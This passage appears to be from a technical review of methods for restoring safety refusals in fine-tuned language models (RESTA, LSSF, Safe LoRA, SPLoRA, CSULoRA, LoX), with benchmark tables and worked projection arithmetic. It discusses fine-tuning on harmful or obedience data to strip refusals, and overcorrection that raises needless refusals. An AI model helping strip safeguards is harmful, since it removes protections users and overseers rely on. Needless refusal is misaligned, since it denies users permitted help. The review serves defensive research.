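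The researchers tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English, on code, or on mathematics, with γ = 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged 2.2% of the original model's answers unsafe on CATQA, a list of 550 harmful questions the researchers wrote. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average to 33.6%, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2%. For full fine-tuning, RESTA lowered the average from 22.2% to 4.7%. The researchers had used 100 CATQA questions to make the vector, so HarmfulQA, a list with different categories, is a more independent test. RESTA reduced unsafe answers on HarmfulQA from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA fine-tuning.

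The reported drop in task scores was small, with an average relative loss of 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. The largest loss was on code after LoRA, where the score fell from 15.85 to 14.63. For the model trained on Chinese instructions, task performance stayed close to its original level for values of γ up to about 1.

### Later tests found higher costs

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) tested RESTA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models in LSSF's main experiments. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, raised Qwen's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0%, and RESTA lowered it to 56.3%. Llama's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.2%, then fell to 74.2%. RESTA thus erased about nine tenths of each model's gain. It restored safety more fully in Llama than in Qwen. On DirectHarm, a list of harmful prompts, RESTA reduced Llama's share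 of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 11.9%, close to the original model's 11.3%. It reduced Qwen's share from 22.1% to 18.3%, about halfway back to the original model's 14.2%.

The right strength also depends on what the model learned during fine-tuning. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA at a fixed γ = 1 to Llama3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on harmful data from three sources. With 100 examples from one dataset, RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99%. With 500 from another, the share rose only from 10% to 15%, and with 1,000 from a third, it fell from 11% to 8%. They then increased the strength for the 500-example dataset until 74.4% of answers were safe. At that strength, a separate model fine-tuned to summarise dialogues lost nearly all of that ability, and its word-overlap score fell from 50.4 to 6.3. A company that applies one correction to all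 its customers' models would face this trade-off between safety and task performance.

Li and colleagues also kept RESTA's addition but replaced the safety vector with a rank-64 LoRA that they trained to restore refusals while preserving performance on harmless tasks. This reached 97.8% safe answers with a summarisation score of 46.3. Much of RESTA's performance loss therefore comes from the contents of the vector and not from adding it, which supports LSSF's premise that an ordinary safety vector contains unwanted material. Low rank alone did not preserve performance, however. When the researchers left harmless tasks out of the training objective, a LoRA of the same rank cut the model's MMLU score from 68.30 to 24.73, about what guessing would achieve, and the model kept repeating the same tokens.

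*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence that part of a vector can restore more safety than the whole. Subtracting a full harm vector, the reverse of a safety vector, from Llama-2-7B-Chat left the rate of harmful answers on HarmfulQA almost unchanged, at 24.4% compared with 24.0% before. Subtracting only the vector's largest entries reduced the rate to 9.0%. This method selects individual weights by size and ignores the directions of a layer's output, so its benefit does not by itself show that safety occupies a subspace.

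### LSSF from start to finish

LSSF processes each weight matrix in four steps:

1. Obtain the safety vector δ_safe in the same way as RESTA.
2. Build the matrix P′ from the aligned model's activations as it refuses harmful requests, with the entropy rule choosing the rank.
3. Multiply to get P′δ_safe, which keeps the part of the safety vector that writes to the retained directions and amplifies the leading ones.
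4. Scale the result by α and add it to the fine-tuned weights: θ′ = θ_ft + αP′δ_safe.

Only the last step involves the fine-tuned model, so a developer can compute P′δ_safe once and reuse it for every model fine-tuned from the same aligned model, without further training. The drawback is that the correction does not depend on how far a particular model has drifted.

To continue the worked example, take the layer whose strongest output direction is u₁ = (0.8, 0.6), with the unweighted projector P = u₁u₁ᵀ. Let the safety vector be δ = [[3, 1], [1, −2]], which is unrealistically large but keeps the arithmetic simple. Then

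Pδ = [[2.4, −0.32], [1.8, −0.24]].

Both columns are now multiples of u₁, so the correction can change the output only in that direction. The squared norm falls from 15 to 9.16, an energy share of 61%. A random direction would keep 50% on average, and the best rank-one approximation of δ would keep 68%. By this measure, u₁ is not strongly related to δ. But the projection keeps 88% of the squared size of δ's effect on the outputs for the two calibration inputs, (10, 0) and (0, 2), because most of what it removes acts on the smaller second input.

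The weights in P′ can make the correction larger than the vector it came from. If the layer keeps both directions and the strongest has a weight of 1.5, then

P′δ = [[6, 0.6], [3.25, −2.3]],

which is 1.9 times as long as δ. In a real layer the increase is probably smaller, since most of the retained directions should have weights near 1. Still, one shouldn't think of LSSF as a gentler dose of RESTA. Depending on the settings, it can push harder.

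### The assumed split of the fine-tuning update

Zhou and colleagues justify the addition by splitting the downstream update, the change in weights from fine-tuning, into three parts:

δ_DST = τ_DST − τ_safe + τ̂_DST.

Here τ_DST is the change that the task needs, −τ_safe is the safety drift, and τ̂_DST is a remainder in other directions. Writing τ′_safe for P′δ_safe, the repaired model is

θ′ = θ_safe + τ_DST + (ατ′_safe − τ_safe) + τ̂_DST.

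If the bracket is close to zero, the drift disappears and everything the model learned about the task remains.

LSSF assumes this split. Fine-tuning yields one known matrix, which can be written as a sum of three matrices in infinitely many ways. LSSF does not estimate τ_safe or check that ατ′_safe matches it.

Whether projection helps depends on the drift. If the drift in the worked example is −0.1δ, RESTA with γ = 0.1 cancels it exactly. The projected vector Pδ at the same strength would leave 39% of the drift's energy in the weights, but only 12% of its energy in the outputs for the calibration inputs. If the drift is −0.1Pδ, the projected correction is exact, and RESTA adds an unnecessary change along the direction that P removes, which could hurt the task. Either kind of drift is consistent with the equations, so behavioural tests are needed to justify LSSF.

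### Results on three fine-tuning tasks

Zhou and colleagues used three tasks, each with 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They used LoRA fine-tuning for two classification tasks, AG's News (which has four categories of articles) and Yahoo Answers, and full fine-tuning for the third, answering Chinese medical questions. They also mixed harmful questions and answers into the training data, which helps explain why refusals fell so far.

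Besides RESTA, they compared LSSF with two methods that act during fine-tuning. VLGuard adds examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Lisa alternates between safety data and the user's data and penalises large changes in the weights. Each cell below gives the task score (accuracy for the classification tasks, BLEU for the medical one) followed by the refusal rate on AdvBench.

| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | RESTA | Lisa | LSSF |
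|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG's News | 0.91 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo Answers | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.31 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.99 |
| Llama3.1-8B, AG's News | 0.86 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 1.00 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Yahoo Answers | 0.63 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
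| Llama3.1-8B, medical | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.94 | 0.42 / 0.99 |

LSSF restored refusals in all six cases and lowered the task score by at most 0.02. Its refusal rates on the other two lists of harmful requests were at least 0.93. VLGuard's refusal rates were between 0.78 and 0.98 on AdvBench but no more than 0.34 on CATQA, so results on a single list can be misleading.

The advantage over RESTA is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues ran RESTA at γ = 1, twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, and reported no other setting. On Yahoo Answers with Llama, adding the whole vector gave poor results on both accuracy and safety, which looks more like general damage to the model than too much refusing. Half the strength might have worked better, and a fair comparison would plot safety against task performance for both methods over a range of strengths.

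RESTA's results are harder to explain in light of LSSF's own ablation on medical questions. With η close to 1 and all weights at 1, LSSF adds nearly the whole safety vector, as RESTA does. Yet BLEU fell only slightly in the ablation, while RESTA's BLEU score was 0.34 with Qwen and 0.18 with Llama. Perhaps the weakest directions, which the projection removes, cause most of the loss in BLEU, which would be good evidence for LSSF. But the overall factor α may also have been below 1 in the ablation (the paper gives no separate value for it), or RESTA's scores may have been lowered by an extra step in Zhou's version that drops weights at random.

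The experiment also favoured LSSF because the harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the examples used to derive the safety vector and the calibration prompts all came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The drift and the correction may therefore be more alike than they would be in practice. With RESTA, Li and colleagues got between 8% and 99% safe answers depending on the harmful dataset, which suggests that this similarity could matter a lot. The main experiments also don't show how LSSF performs after fine-tuning on purely harmless data.

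LSSF seems to do more than cancel the drift. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had a refusal rate of 0.87 on AdvBench before any fine-tuning, and the repaired models reached 0.99 or 1.00. If both experiments scored AdvBench in the same way, the correction made the model refuse more often than the original. When Zhou and colleagues increased the amount of harmful data in the Yahoo Answers training set, the repaired models' accuracy and refusal rates changed little. This also suggests overcorrection, because a correction of fixed size that is strong enough for the most damaged model is probably too strong for the least damaged one.

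### A test on general ability

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues checked whether projection can remove the unwanted part of a safety vector. As the safety vector, they used the change in weights from the extra jailbreak training that had sharply lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score. This vector comes from real safety training rather than from reversing a harmful fine-tuning. Adding all of it to the original model reproduces the safety-tuned model. They compared that model with one made by adding only the projected part.

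They also compared it with DARE (Drop And REscale), a model-merging method from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, an entry of 3 becomes either 0 or 6, so its expected value is still 3. A linear layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its expected output also stays the same. In a layer with thousands of inputs, the random errors largely cancel.

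Yu and colleagues could drop 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the update's entries with little loss of performance, and larger models tolerated higher drop rates. Without rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% made results noticeably worse. DARE also works only when the weight changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002, but further pre-training can produce changes of around 0.03, and DARE then fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already combined DARE with RESTA by applying DARE to the fine-tuning update with p = 0.3. After LoRA, this slightly reduced unsafe answers on CATQA, from 13.2% to 12.2%.

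The table gives the results for safety vectors from full fine-tuning and from LoRA. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of 23 difficult tasks.

| Version of Llama3.1-8B | AdvBench refusals | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 68.29 | 82.79 | 69.14 | 81.65 |
| Safety-tuned, full | 0.98 | 20.03 | 80.97 | 69.14 | 35.01 |
| DARE, full | 0.98 | 20.03 | 80.97 | 69.14 | 45.87 |
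| LSSF, full | 0.98 | 68.52 | 84.52 | 69.17 | 81.88 |
| Safety-tuned, LoRA | 0.99 | 31.42 | 82.56 | 67.28 | 45.79 |
| DARE, LoRA | 0.99 | 31.89 | 82.41 | 67.45 | 56.91 |
| LSSF, LoRA | 0.99 | 68.20 | 83.78 | 69.18 | 82.42 |

The paper's strongest evidence for LSSF is its comparison with safety tuning. Both gave the same refusal rate, but safety tuning cut the BBH score from 68.29 to 20.03, while the projected vector left it at 68.52. LoRA produced the same pattern.

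What the projection removed is less clear. A model that still solves 81% of maths problems can presumably still reason. The safety-tuned model may have refused many BBH questions, or answered them in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. If so, the projection removed a habit in how the model answers, which might be easier to separate from refusal than an ability like arithmetic would be.

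DARE is also a weak baseline here. It preserves the expected effect of a vector, including the unwanted effects, so there was little reason to expect it to keep the BBH score from falling. Its scores after full fine-tuning are also odd because they match the safety-tuned model's on every benchmark except IFEval, whereas random changes to the weights would normally change at least a few answers. The reported scores may contain an error, so the LoRA results, which don't have this problem, are safer to rely on.

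A more informative comparison would be the unprojected vector at lower strength. The refusal rate only had to rise from 0.87 to 0.98, and perhaps adding the full vector at a third of its strength would have achieved that with much less damage to BBH scores. If so, the gain would come from making a smaller edit rather than from the choice of directions.

### Gaps in the evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF on models with up to 14 billion weights. For Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, refusal rates after the repair were between 0.93 and 1.00, and accuracy varied by at most 0.02 within each classification task. The method therefore works similarly at these sizes, but much larger models could behave differently. The researchers did not test Llama-3.1-405B, citing their budget.

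Neither the ablations nor the main experiments include a random-subspace control. The results therefore show that the full LSSF method works on these tasks, but not that it works because it found a safety subspace.

Independent tests of LSSF are hard to find. Djuhera and colleagues and Li and colleagues both compare several ways to repair fine-tuned models, but neither comparison includes LSSF. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a later, related method that injects a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with refusing, into a low-rank safety-related space of the fine-tuned model. If that method works, it would support the general approach but would not confirm LSSF's numbers.

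Zhou and colleagues also don't measure how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. The classification scores are some evidence against needless refusals, since a model that refused to sort news articles would score badly. But those articles rarely resemble requests that sound alarming but are harmless, which would be a better test.

High scores on knowledge tests don't rule out an increase in refusals of harmless requests. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a method that adds refusals by editing only the parts of a network that cause them. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the edits raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.4% to between 3.4% and 11.4%, depending on the type of harm they targeted. MMLU scores also rose, from 34.2 to between 35.6 and 39.2.

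*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used a broader set of measures that would also suit LSSF. It repaired publicly available fine-tuned models with a rank-one change to the weights and measured safety, cyber misuse, general ability and refusals of harmless prompts. On eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, safety improved by about 8.5 points on average, with little change in needless refusals or general ability. Safety also improved on models derived from Qwen3-1.7B, but choosing a direction involved a sharper trade-off with needless refusals and general ability.

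## Projecting the fine-tuning update instead

RESTA and LSSF keep the fine-tuning update unchanged and add a safety vector on top. The alternative is to filter the update, keeping the part that seems compatible with the model's safety training and weakening or removing the rest. A filter adds no push towards refusal, so it should avoid the overcorrection that a safety vector of fixed strength can cause. But it can work only if the harmful part of the update lies outside the directions it keeps.

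### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, filter LoRA updates after training. They need no data, only the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model. For each weight matrix with a LoRA update Δ, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. By default, these are the chat model and the base model that a developer has published, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B.
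2. Build the matrix Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the textbook formula for projecting onto all the output directions that V can write to.
3. Measure the cosine of the angle between Δ and ĈΔ.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace Δ with ĈΔ. Otherwise keep Δ unchanged.

V is a safety vector as defined here, although turning a base model into a chat model also teaches it to follow instructions. When Ĉ is a true projector, the cosine in step 3 is the square root of the share of the update's energy that lies in the subspace, because ⟨Δ, ĈΔ⟩ = ‖ĈΔ‖². A threshold of 0.35 then selects the matrices where this share is below about 12%.

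In their most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 dialogue summarisation examples mixed with 100 harmful examples. The LoRA had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with reference summaries.

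| Model | Version | ROUGE-1 | Harmfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| | LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 28.7% | 1.10 | 6.4% |
| | LoRA | 49.4% | 1.65 | 20.6% |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.0% | 1.27 | 10.3% |

Safe LoRA removed most of the damage and kept nearly all of the gain in summarisation. For Llama-2, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, or about 11%. Llama-3 needed about 35%, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to weaker alignment. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because the two models were about equally safe before fine-tuning, and the researchers used a learning rate 20 times higher for Llama-3 than for Llama-2 when removing its refusals with purely harmful data.

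The number of projected matrices also depends on the training data. Hsu and colleagues projected 7, 18 and 34 matrices of Llama-2 when 10%, 30% and 50% of the training examples were harmful. The harmfulness score ended between 1.2 and 1.3 each time, down from as much as 3.9, and ROUGE-1 stayed near 49%. They don't say whether a single threshold produced all three counts. If it didn't, a developer would have to know roughly how much harmful data a customer had used to choose one.

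Small differences in these results mean little, because what appears to be the same Llama-2 experiment without the filter has a harmfulness score of 2.63 in one table and 1.53 in another. The benefit varied between models. On Gemma, the same mixture raised attack success to 93.3%, and Safe LoRA lowered it only to 32.4% while ROUGE-1 fell from 50.0% to 46.5%. When the summarisation data contained nothing harmful, the filter lowered Llama-3's ROUGE-1 by 1.4 points with almost no gain in safety.

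The filter did better on Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset that Qi and colleagues had found to weaken refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on about 50,000 Alpaca examples raised attack success to 86.7%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.7%. Adding a few safety examples to the training data, a common defence, left attack success at 80%, probably because they were too small a share of the data to have much effect.

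### Why truncation matters

The formula for Ĉ has a flaw that Hsu and colleagues do not discuss. If V is square and invertible, then (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and so

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

The projector is the identity and removes nothing, so every cosine is 1 and no threshold below 1 would select any layer. In terms of the SVD, Ĉ equals UUᵀ, where U contains all of V's output directions, and this product is the identity when those directions span the whole output space.

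This is the normal case for the matrices in these experiments. In Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices are square, with 4,096 rows and columns, and a weight change from full training almost always has full rank. *LoX* shows that the singular values of such a change fall off slowly. In versions of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had trained for safety themselves, the top 10 output directions held 15 to 22% of the change's energy and the top 2,000 held about 93%. An untruncated projector gives the directions that hold the remaining 7% the same weight as the top ones.

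The value matrix in Llama-3-8B has 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so VᵀV has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, again gives the identity if V has full rank. Among full-rank matrices, only those with more outputs than inputs give a projector other than the identity. For an MLP matrix with 11,008 outputs and 4,096 inputs, the projector would keep about 37% of a random update.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster form,

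C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

which took them 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17. They call it an approximation, but it behaves very differently. Since VVᵀ has the same output directions as V and the squares of its singular values, C multiplies whatever lies along direction i by σᵢ²/‖V‖. Suppose V has singular values 3 and 1, so that ‖V‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16. The factors are then as follows:

| Filter | Factor along u₁ | Factor along u₂ |
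|---|---|---|
| Exact form Ĉ | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated projector, r = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast form C | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| Fast form C, with V a hundred times smaller | 0.028 | 0.0032 |

Scaling V down doesn't change its directions, so a projector would stay the same. The fast form shrinks in proportion, but its cosine with the original update doesn't change. The size of V therefore affects how much of the selected layers' updates remains, but not which layers the threshold selects.

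A rough estimate suggests that the fast form would delete most of a typical update. The factors σᵢ²/‖V‖ add up to ‖V‖, so for a square matrix their average equals the root-mean-square entry of V. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002. If this also holds for the step from base to chat model, the average factor is at most 0.002, though a few leading directions may have much larger factors.

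The reported scores fit this estimate. In a separate test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples alone and projected every adapted matrix. The table below includes MT-Bench, which rates general helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.058 | 6.31 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| With the fast form C | 1.055 | 6.34 |
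| With the exact form Ĉ | 1.18 | 5.96 |

With the fast form, filtering practically restores the original model, as discarding the LoRA would, and the attack success rate is identical at 3.03%. The same happened after full fine-tuning on these examples. The choice of unaligned model, either the published base model or a chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful data, also made almost no difference, as one would expect if any small V erases the update.

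The exact form is harder to explain. The matrix that Hsu and colleagues computed can't have acted as the identity, because the model would then have kept the harmfulness score of 4.66. Limited numerical precision is one possible reason. Forming VᵀV squares the singular values, so if those of V span a factor of 10,000, those of VᵀV span a factor of 100 million. That is more than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve, and the computed inverse may be far from the true one. Computing the matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) would be an easy check, since a projector's trace equals the number of directions it keeps, but no one seems to have published the result.

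The results on mixed data are therefore better evidence for switching off a few well-chosen LoRA updates than for projecting them onto a safety subspace. In Llama-2, the other 57 updates were enough to preserve the summarisation skill.

### Updates that point backwards

Truncation would make the projector actually filter updates, but it would still keep or remove a direction regardless of its sign. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by −½V, which undoes half of the safety training. This update lies entirely within the subspace, so it passes the threshold test with a cosine of 1, and projection would leave it unchanged.

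RESTA also assumes this kind of damage. If that assumption is right, Safe LoRA would keep the drift and discard much of the task update. If the damage instead lies outside the subspace, a filter can remove it, but a projected safety vector can't cancel it directly. The two approaches make opposite assumptions about where the damage lies, but both could still restore refusals in practice, for example if RESTA pushes the model far enough in a safe direction or Safe LoRA deletes most of the update.

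Yang, Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for the assumption behind filtering. They changed model weights either along the direction from an unaligned model to an aligned one or at right angles to it. Changes along the direction largely preserved safety, while orthogonal changes quickly destroyed it, and they describe safe models as lying in a narrow basin. However, in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every update is nearly orthogonal to any one direction, so the finding may mean only that most sufficiently large changes damage safety. Even along that direction, a long enough step backwards leads to the unaligned model.

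### Deleting the most distant layers

If projecting a layer's update comes close to deleting it, one might as well delete it. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, do this with a method they call SPLoRA. They build a projector P from the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights as Hsu and colleagues, also without truncation, and measure the distance

d = ‖Δ − PΔ‖

for each layer. They then remove the LoRA update from the 10 layers with the highest scores on a measure called E-DIEM:

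E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/IQR × (d − mean distance).

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest possible distances, and IQR is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the distances. Ao and colleagues present this measure as better suited to high-dimensional weights than a cosine. The range, the IQR and the mean are the same for every layer, so E-DIEM ranks the layers in the same order as d, and the rescaling doesn't change which layers are pruned when the rule is to prune the top 10.

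SPLoRA does differ from Safe LoRA in using a distance instead of an angle. Unlike a cosine, the distance d grows with the length of the update, so SPLoRA tends to remove the updates that changed the weights most. If P really were the identity, all the distances would be zero, apart from rounding errors, and the ranking would be meaningless.

Ao and colleagues also tested a variant, SRLoRA, that selects layers in the same way but replaces their updates with the projected ones. They fine-tuned several models on dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples:

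| Method | Llama-2-7B: ROUGE-1 | Llama-2-7B: attack success | Gemma-7B: ROUGE-1 | Gemma-7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 31.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 70.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 29.2% | 8.6% | 33.7% | 33.6% |
| SRLoRA (projects) | 31.1% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| SPLoRA (deletes) | 30.9% | 6.9% | 34.3% | 25.6% |

On Llama-2, projecting the update gave nearly the same results as deleting it. The part that the projection kept apparently made little difference to summarisation or safety, which again suggests that the computed projection removed almost everything in the selected layers.

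SPLoRA outperforms Safe LoRA by modest margins, and some of the numbers need checking. Ao and colleagues report an average harmfulness score of 0.79 for SPLoRA after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is impossible on their scale from 1 to 5. They also report that pruning shortens the time to generate answers by about 12% compared with the pre-trained model. The pre-trained model has no LoRA updates, so the pruned model may have been faster because it wrote shorter answers.

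### Shrinking the update smoothly

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, truncate the subspace and avoid the all-or-nothing decision about each layer. They take the SVD of V and keep enough directions to cover 95% of its energy. The output directions give a projector P and the input directions a projector Q, which together split a LoRA update into four blocks:

- PΔQ, which reads from and writes to the directions of the alignment change
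- PΔ(I − Q), which only writes to them
- (I − P)ΔQ, which only reads from them
- (I − P)Δ(I − Q), which does neither

CSULoRA then looks for the matrix X that stays close to Δ but has little energy in the last three blocks. It minimises

½‖X − Δ‖² + ½(λ₁‖PX(I − Q)‖² + λ₂‖(I − P)XQ‖² + λ₃‖(I − P)X(I − Q)‖²).

The four blocks are orthogonal to each other, so each can be solved separately. PΔQ carries no penalty and stays as it is. For any other block Δ_b, setting the derivative to zero gives X_b − Δ_b + λ_bX_b = 0, and so

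X_b = Δ_b / (1 + λ_b).

The penalties come from the update itself. If E_b is the energy of a block, E_in the energy of PΔQ and E the total,

λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05E).

A block that is large compared with PΔQ therefore shrinks more. The term 0.05E keeps the penalty finite when PΔQ is close to zero. λ_b is at most 20, which shrinks the block to about 5% of its length. The new matrix can have up to twice the rank of the original LoRA, so a final truncated SVD brings it back to the original rank, with some loss.

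Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers. They measured attack success on AdvBench and the average score on IFEval, which tests ordinary instruction-following.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
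| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA was the only method here that restored safety on both models without dropping below the original IFEval score. It kept 60% of the fine-tuning improvement on Llama and all of it on Gemma. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was about the same as plain LoRA's or slightly higher. Safe LoRA failed completely on one model and worked well on the other.

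The baselines ran at default settings, which may have put them at a disadvantage. For Safe LoRA, the researchers used the released code's default threshold of 0.5. They also tried 0.35, but it selected so few matrices that the result barely differed from plain LoRA. Hsu and colleagues had adjusted the number of projected layers to suit the model and the data, so the failure on Llama may be partly due to an unsuitable threshold.

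It is also unclear how much CSULoRA gains from its choice of directions. If the alignment changes in these models resemble those measured for Llama-2-7B, covering 95% of the energy takes about half of all directions on each side. An update with no special relation to those directions would then have about a quarter of its energy in each of the four blocks. The formula would leave one block unchanged and multiply the other three by 0.55, keeping 47% of the total energy. Multiplying the whole LoRA update by 0.69 would keep the same amount. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not test such uniform shrinking, so a weaker LoRA might have recovered much of the safety on its own.

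The safety measure is also limited, because a program searched the answers for refusal phrases and did not check whether answers without one were harmful. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that the estimated subspace may also capture things other than safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested that possibility directly, as a later section describes.

### Strengthening the alignment update beforehand

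All of these filters depend on someone applying them after fine-tuning. A person who removes a model's refusals on purpose has no reason to do so. *LoX*, short for low-rank extrapolation, addresses this by changing the aligned model before its release:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αUₖUₖᵀΔW_align.

ΔW_align is the change from safety training. The columns of Uₖ are its top k output directions, so the added term is α times the rank-k truncated SVD of ΔW_align. The method pushes the model further in these directions, in the hope that later damage won't cancel all of the safety training.

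To choose k, the researchers added only the top k directions of ΔW_align to the base model and took the smallest k that brought attack success to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. Six directions were enough for Llama-2-7B after safety training on 65,600 examples, and three were enough for the other models tested. These directions hold only a small part of the change's energy, so the result is some of the clearest evidence that a low-rank change can produce refusals. The test used 100 harmful requests and did not check whether the truncated models could still answer ordinary ones.

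With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the strengthened Llama-2 resisted most kinds of fine-tuning much better:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 84% | 42% |

The model still learned the new tasks: its GSM8K accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. The 42% in the last row is the average of three runs that ranged from 12% to 77%. For a Llama-2 with less safety training, LoX raised this attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. LoX hardly helped Mistral-7B against Alpaca, where attack success stayed at 66% or above. Fine-tuning on GSM8K at a high learning rate eliminated LoX's benefit for Llama-2.

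An experiment with different ranks suggests that the choice of directions matters. Against the obedience attack, adding the top 100 directions with α = 1 lowered attack success to 7%. Adding the full update with α = 0.5, a change of similar size, lowered it only to 51%. This comparison comes closer to holding the size of the edit fixed than any of the LSSF tests do, but it doesn't include random directions.

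Strengthening the model makes its answers worse even before anyone fine-tunes it. Llama-2's helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it answered some harmful requests with only "No". With α = 1.5, the answers became incoherent. For one version of Mistral, the researchers had to reduce α to 0.5 to avoid nonsensical output.

They explain the benefit by proposing that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the top directions of ΔW_align. This is close to RESTA's assumption and hard to reconcile with Safe LoRA's. As evidence, they added the later GSM8K update to the safety update and found that the top directions held a smaller share of the norm. For k = 10, that share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in the model with the most safety training.

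However, the share could shrink without fine-tuning counteracting the safety update. A random GSM8K update with about twice the energy of the safety update would dilute the share by roughly the observed amount at all four values of k that the researchers tried. For the model with the least safety training, the GSM8K update would need about five times the energy of the safety update. The measurements therefore fit a simpler account, in which fine-tuning adds a large change in unrelated directions and a model with a larger safety update withstands it better.

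## Why safety damage and its repair might share one subspace

Adding a projected safety vector can cancel safety drift only if the vector and the drift overlap in the weights. Zhou and colleagues claim that each weight matrix has a small set of output directions that contain both the safety damage from later fine-tuning and the correction that repairs it. They also claim that these directions barely move while the model learns a new task. If they are right, this would explain how a correction computed once from the aligned model can repair copies fine-tuned on news articles, web questions and medical dialogues.

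### What a correction leaves behind

For a single weight matrix, let −τ be the safety drift, δ the safety vector and P the projector onto r output directions, so that the correction is αPδ. Multiplying by P puts the correction in the subspace spanned by those directions, so the only open question is whether the drift lies there too. The claim is that it does, which means that Pτ = τ, at least approximately.

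The part of the drift that the correction fails to cancel is τ − αPδ. Splitting τ into Pτ and (I − P)τ gives

τ − αPδ = (I − P)τ + P(τ − αδ).

The two parts on the right are orthogonal, since one lies outside the subspace and the other inside it. Their squared sizes therefore add up:

‖τ − αPδ‖² = ‖(I − P)τ‖² + ‖P(τ − αδ)‖².

The term ‖(I − P)τ‖² is the drift outside the subspace. It does not depend on the strength α, so no choice of α can reduce it. LSSF's amplified matrix P′ cannot reduce it either, because its output lies in the same subspace as P's.

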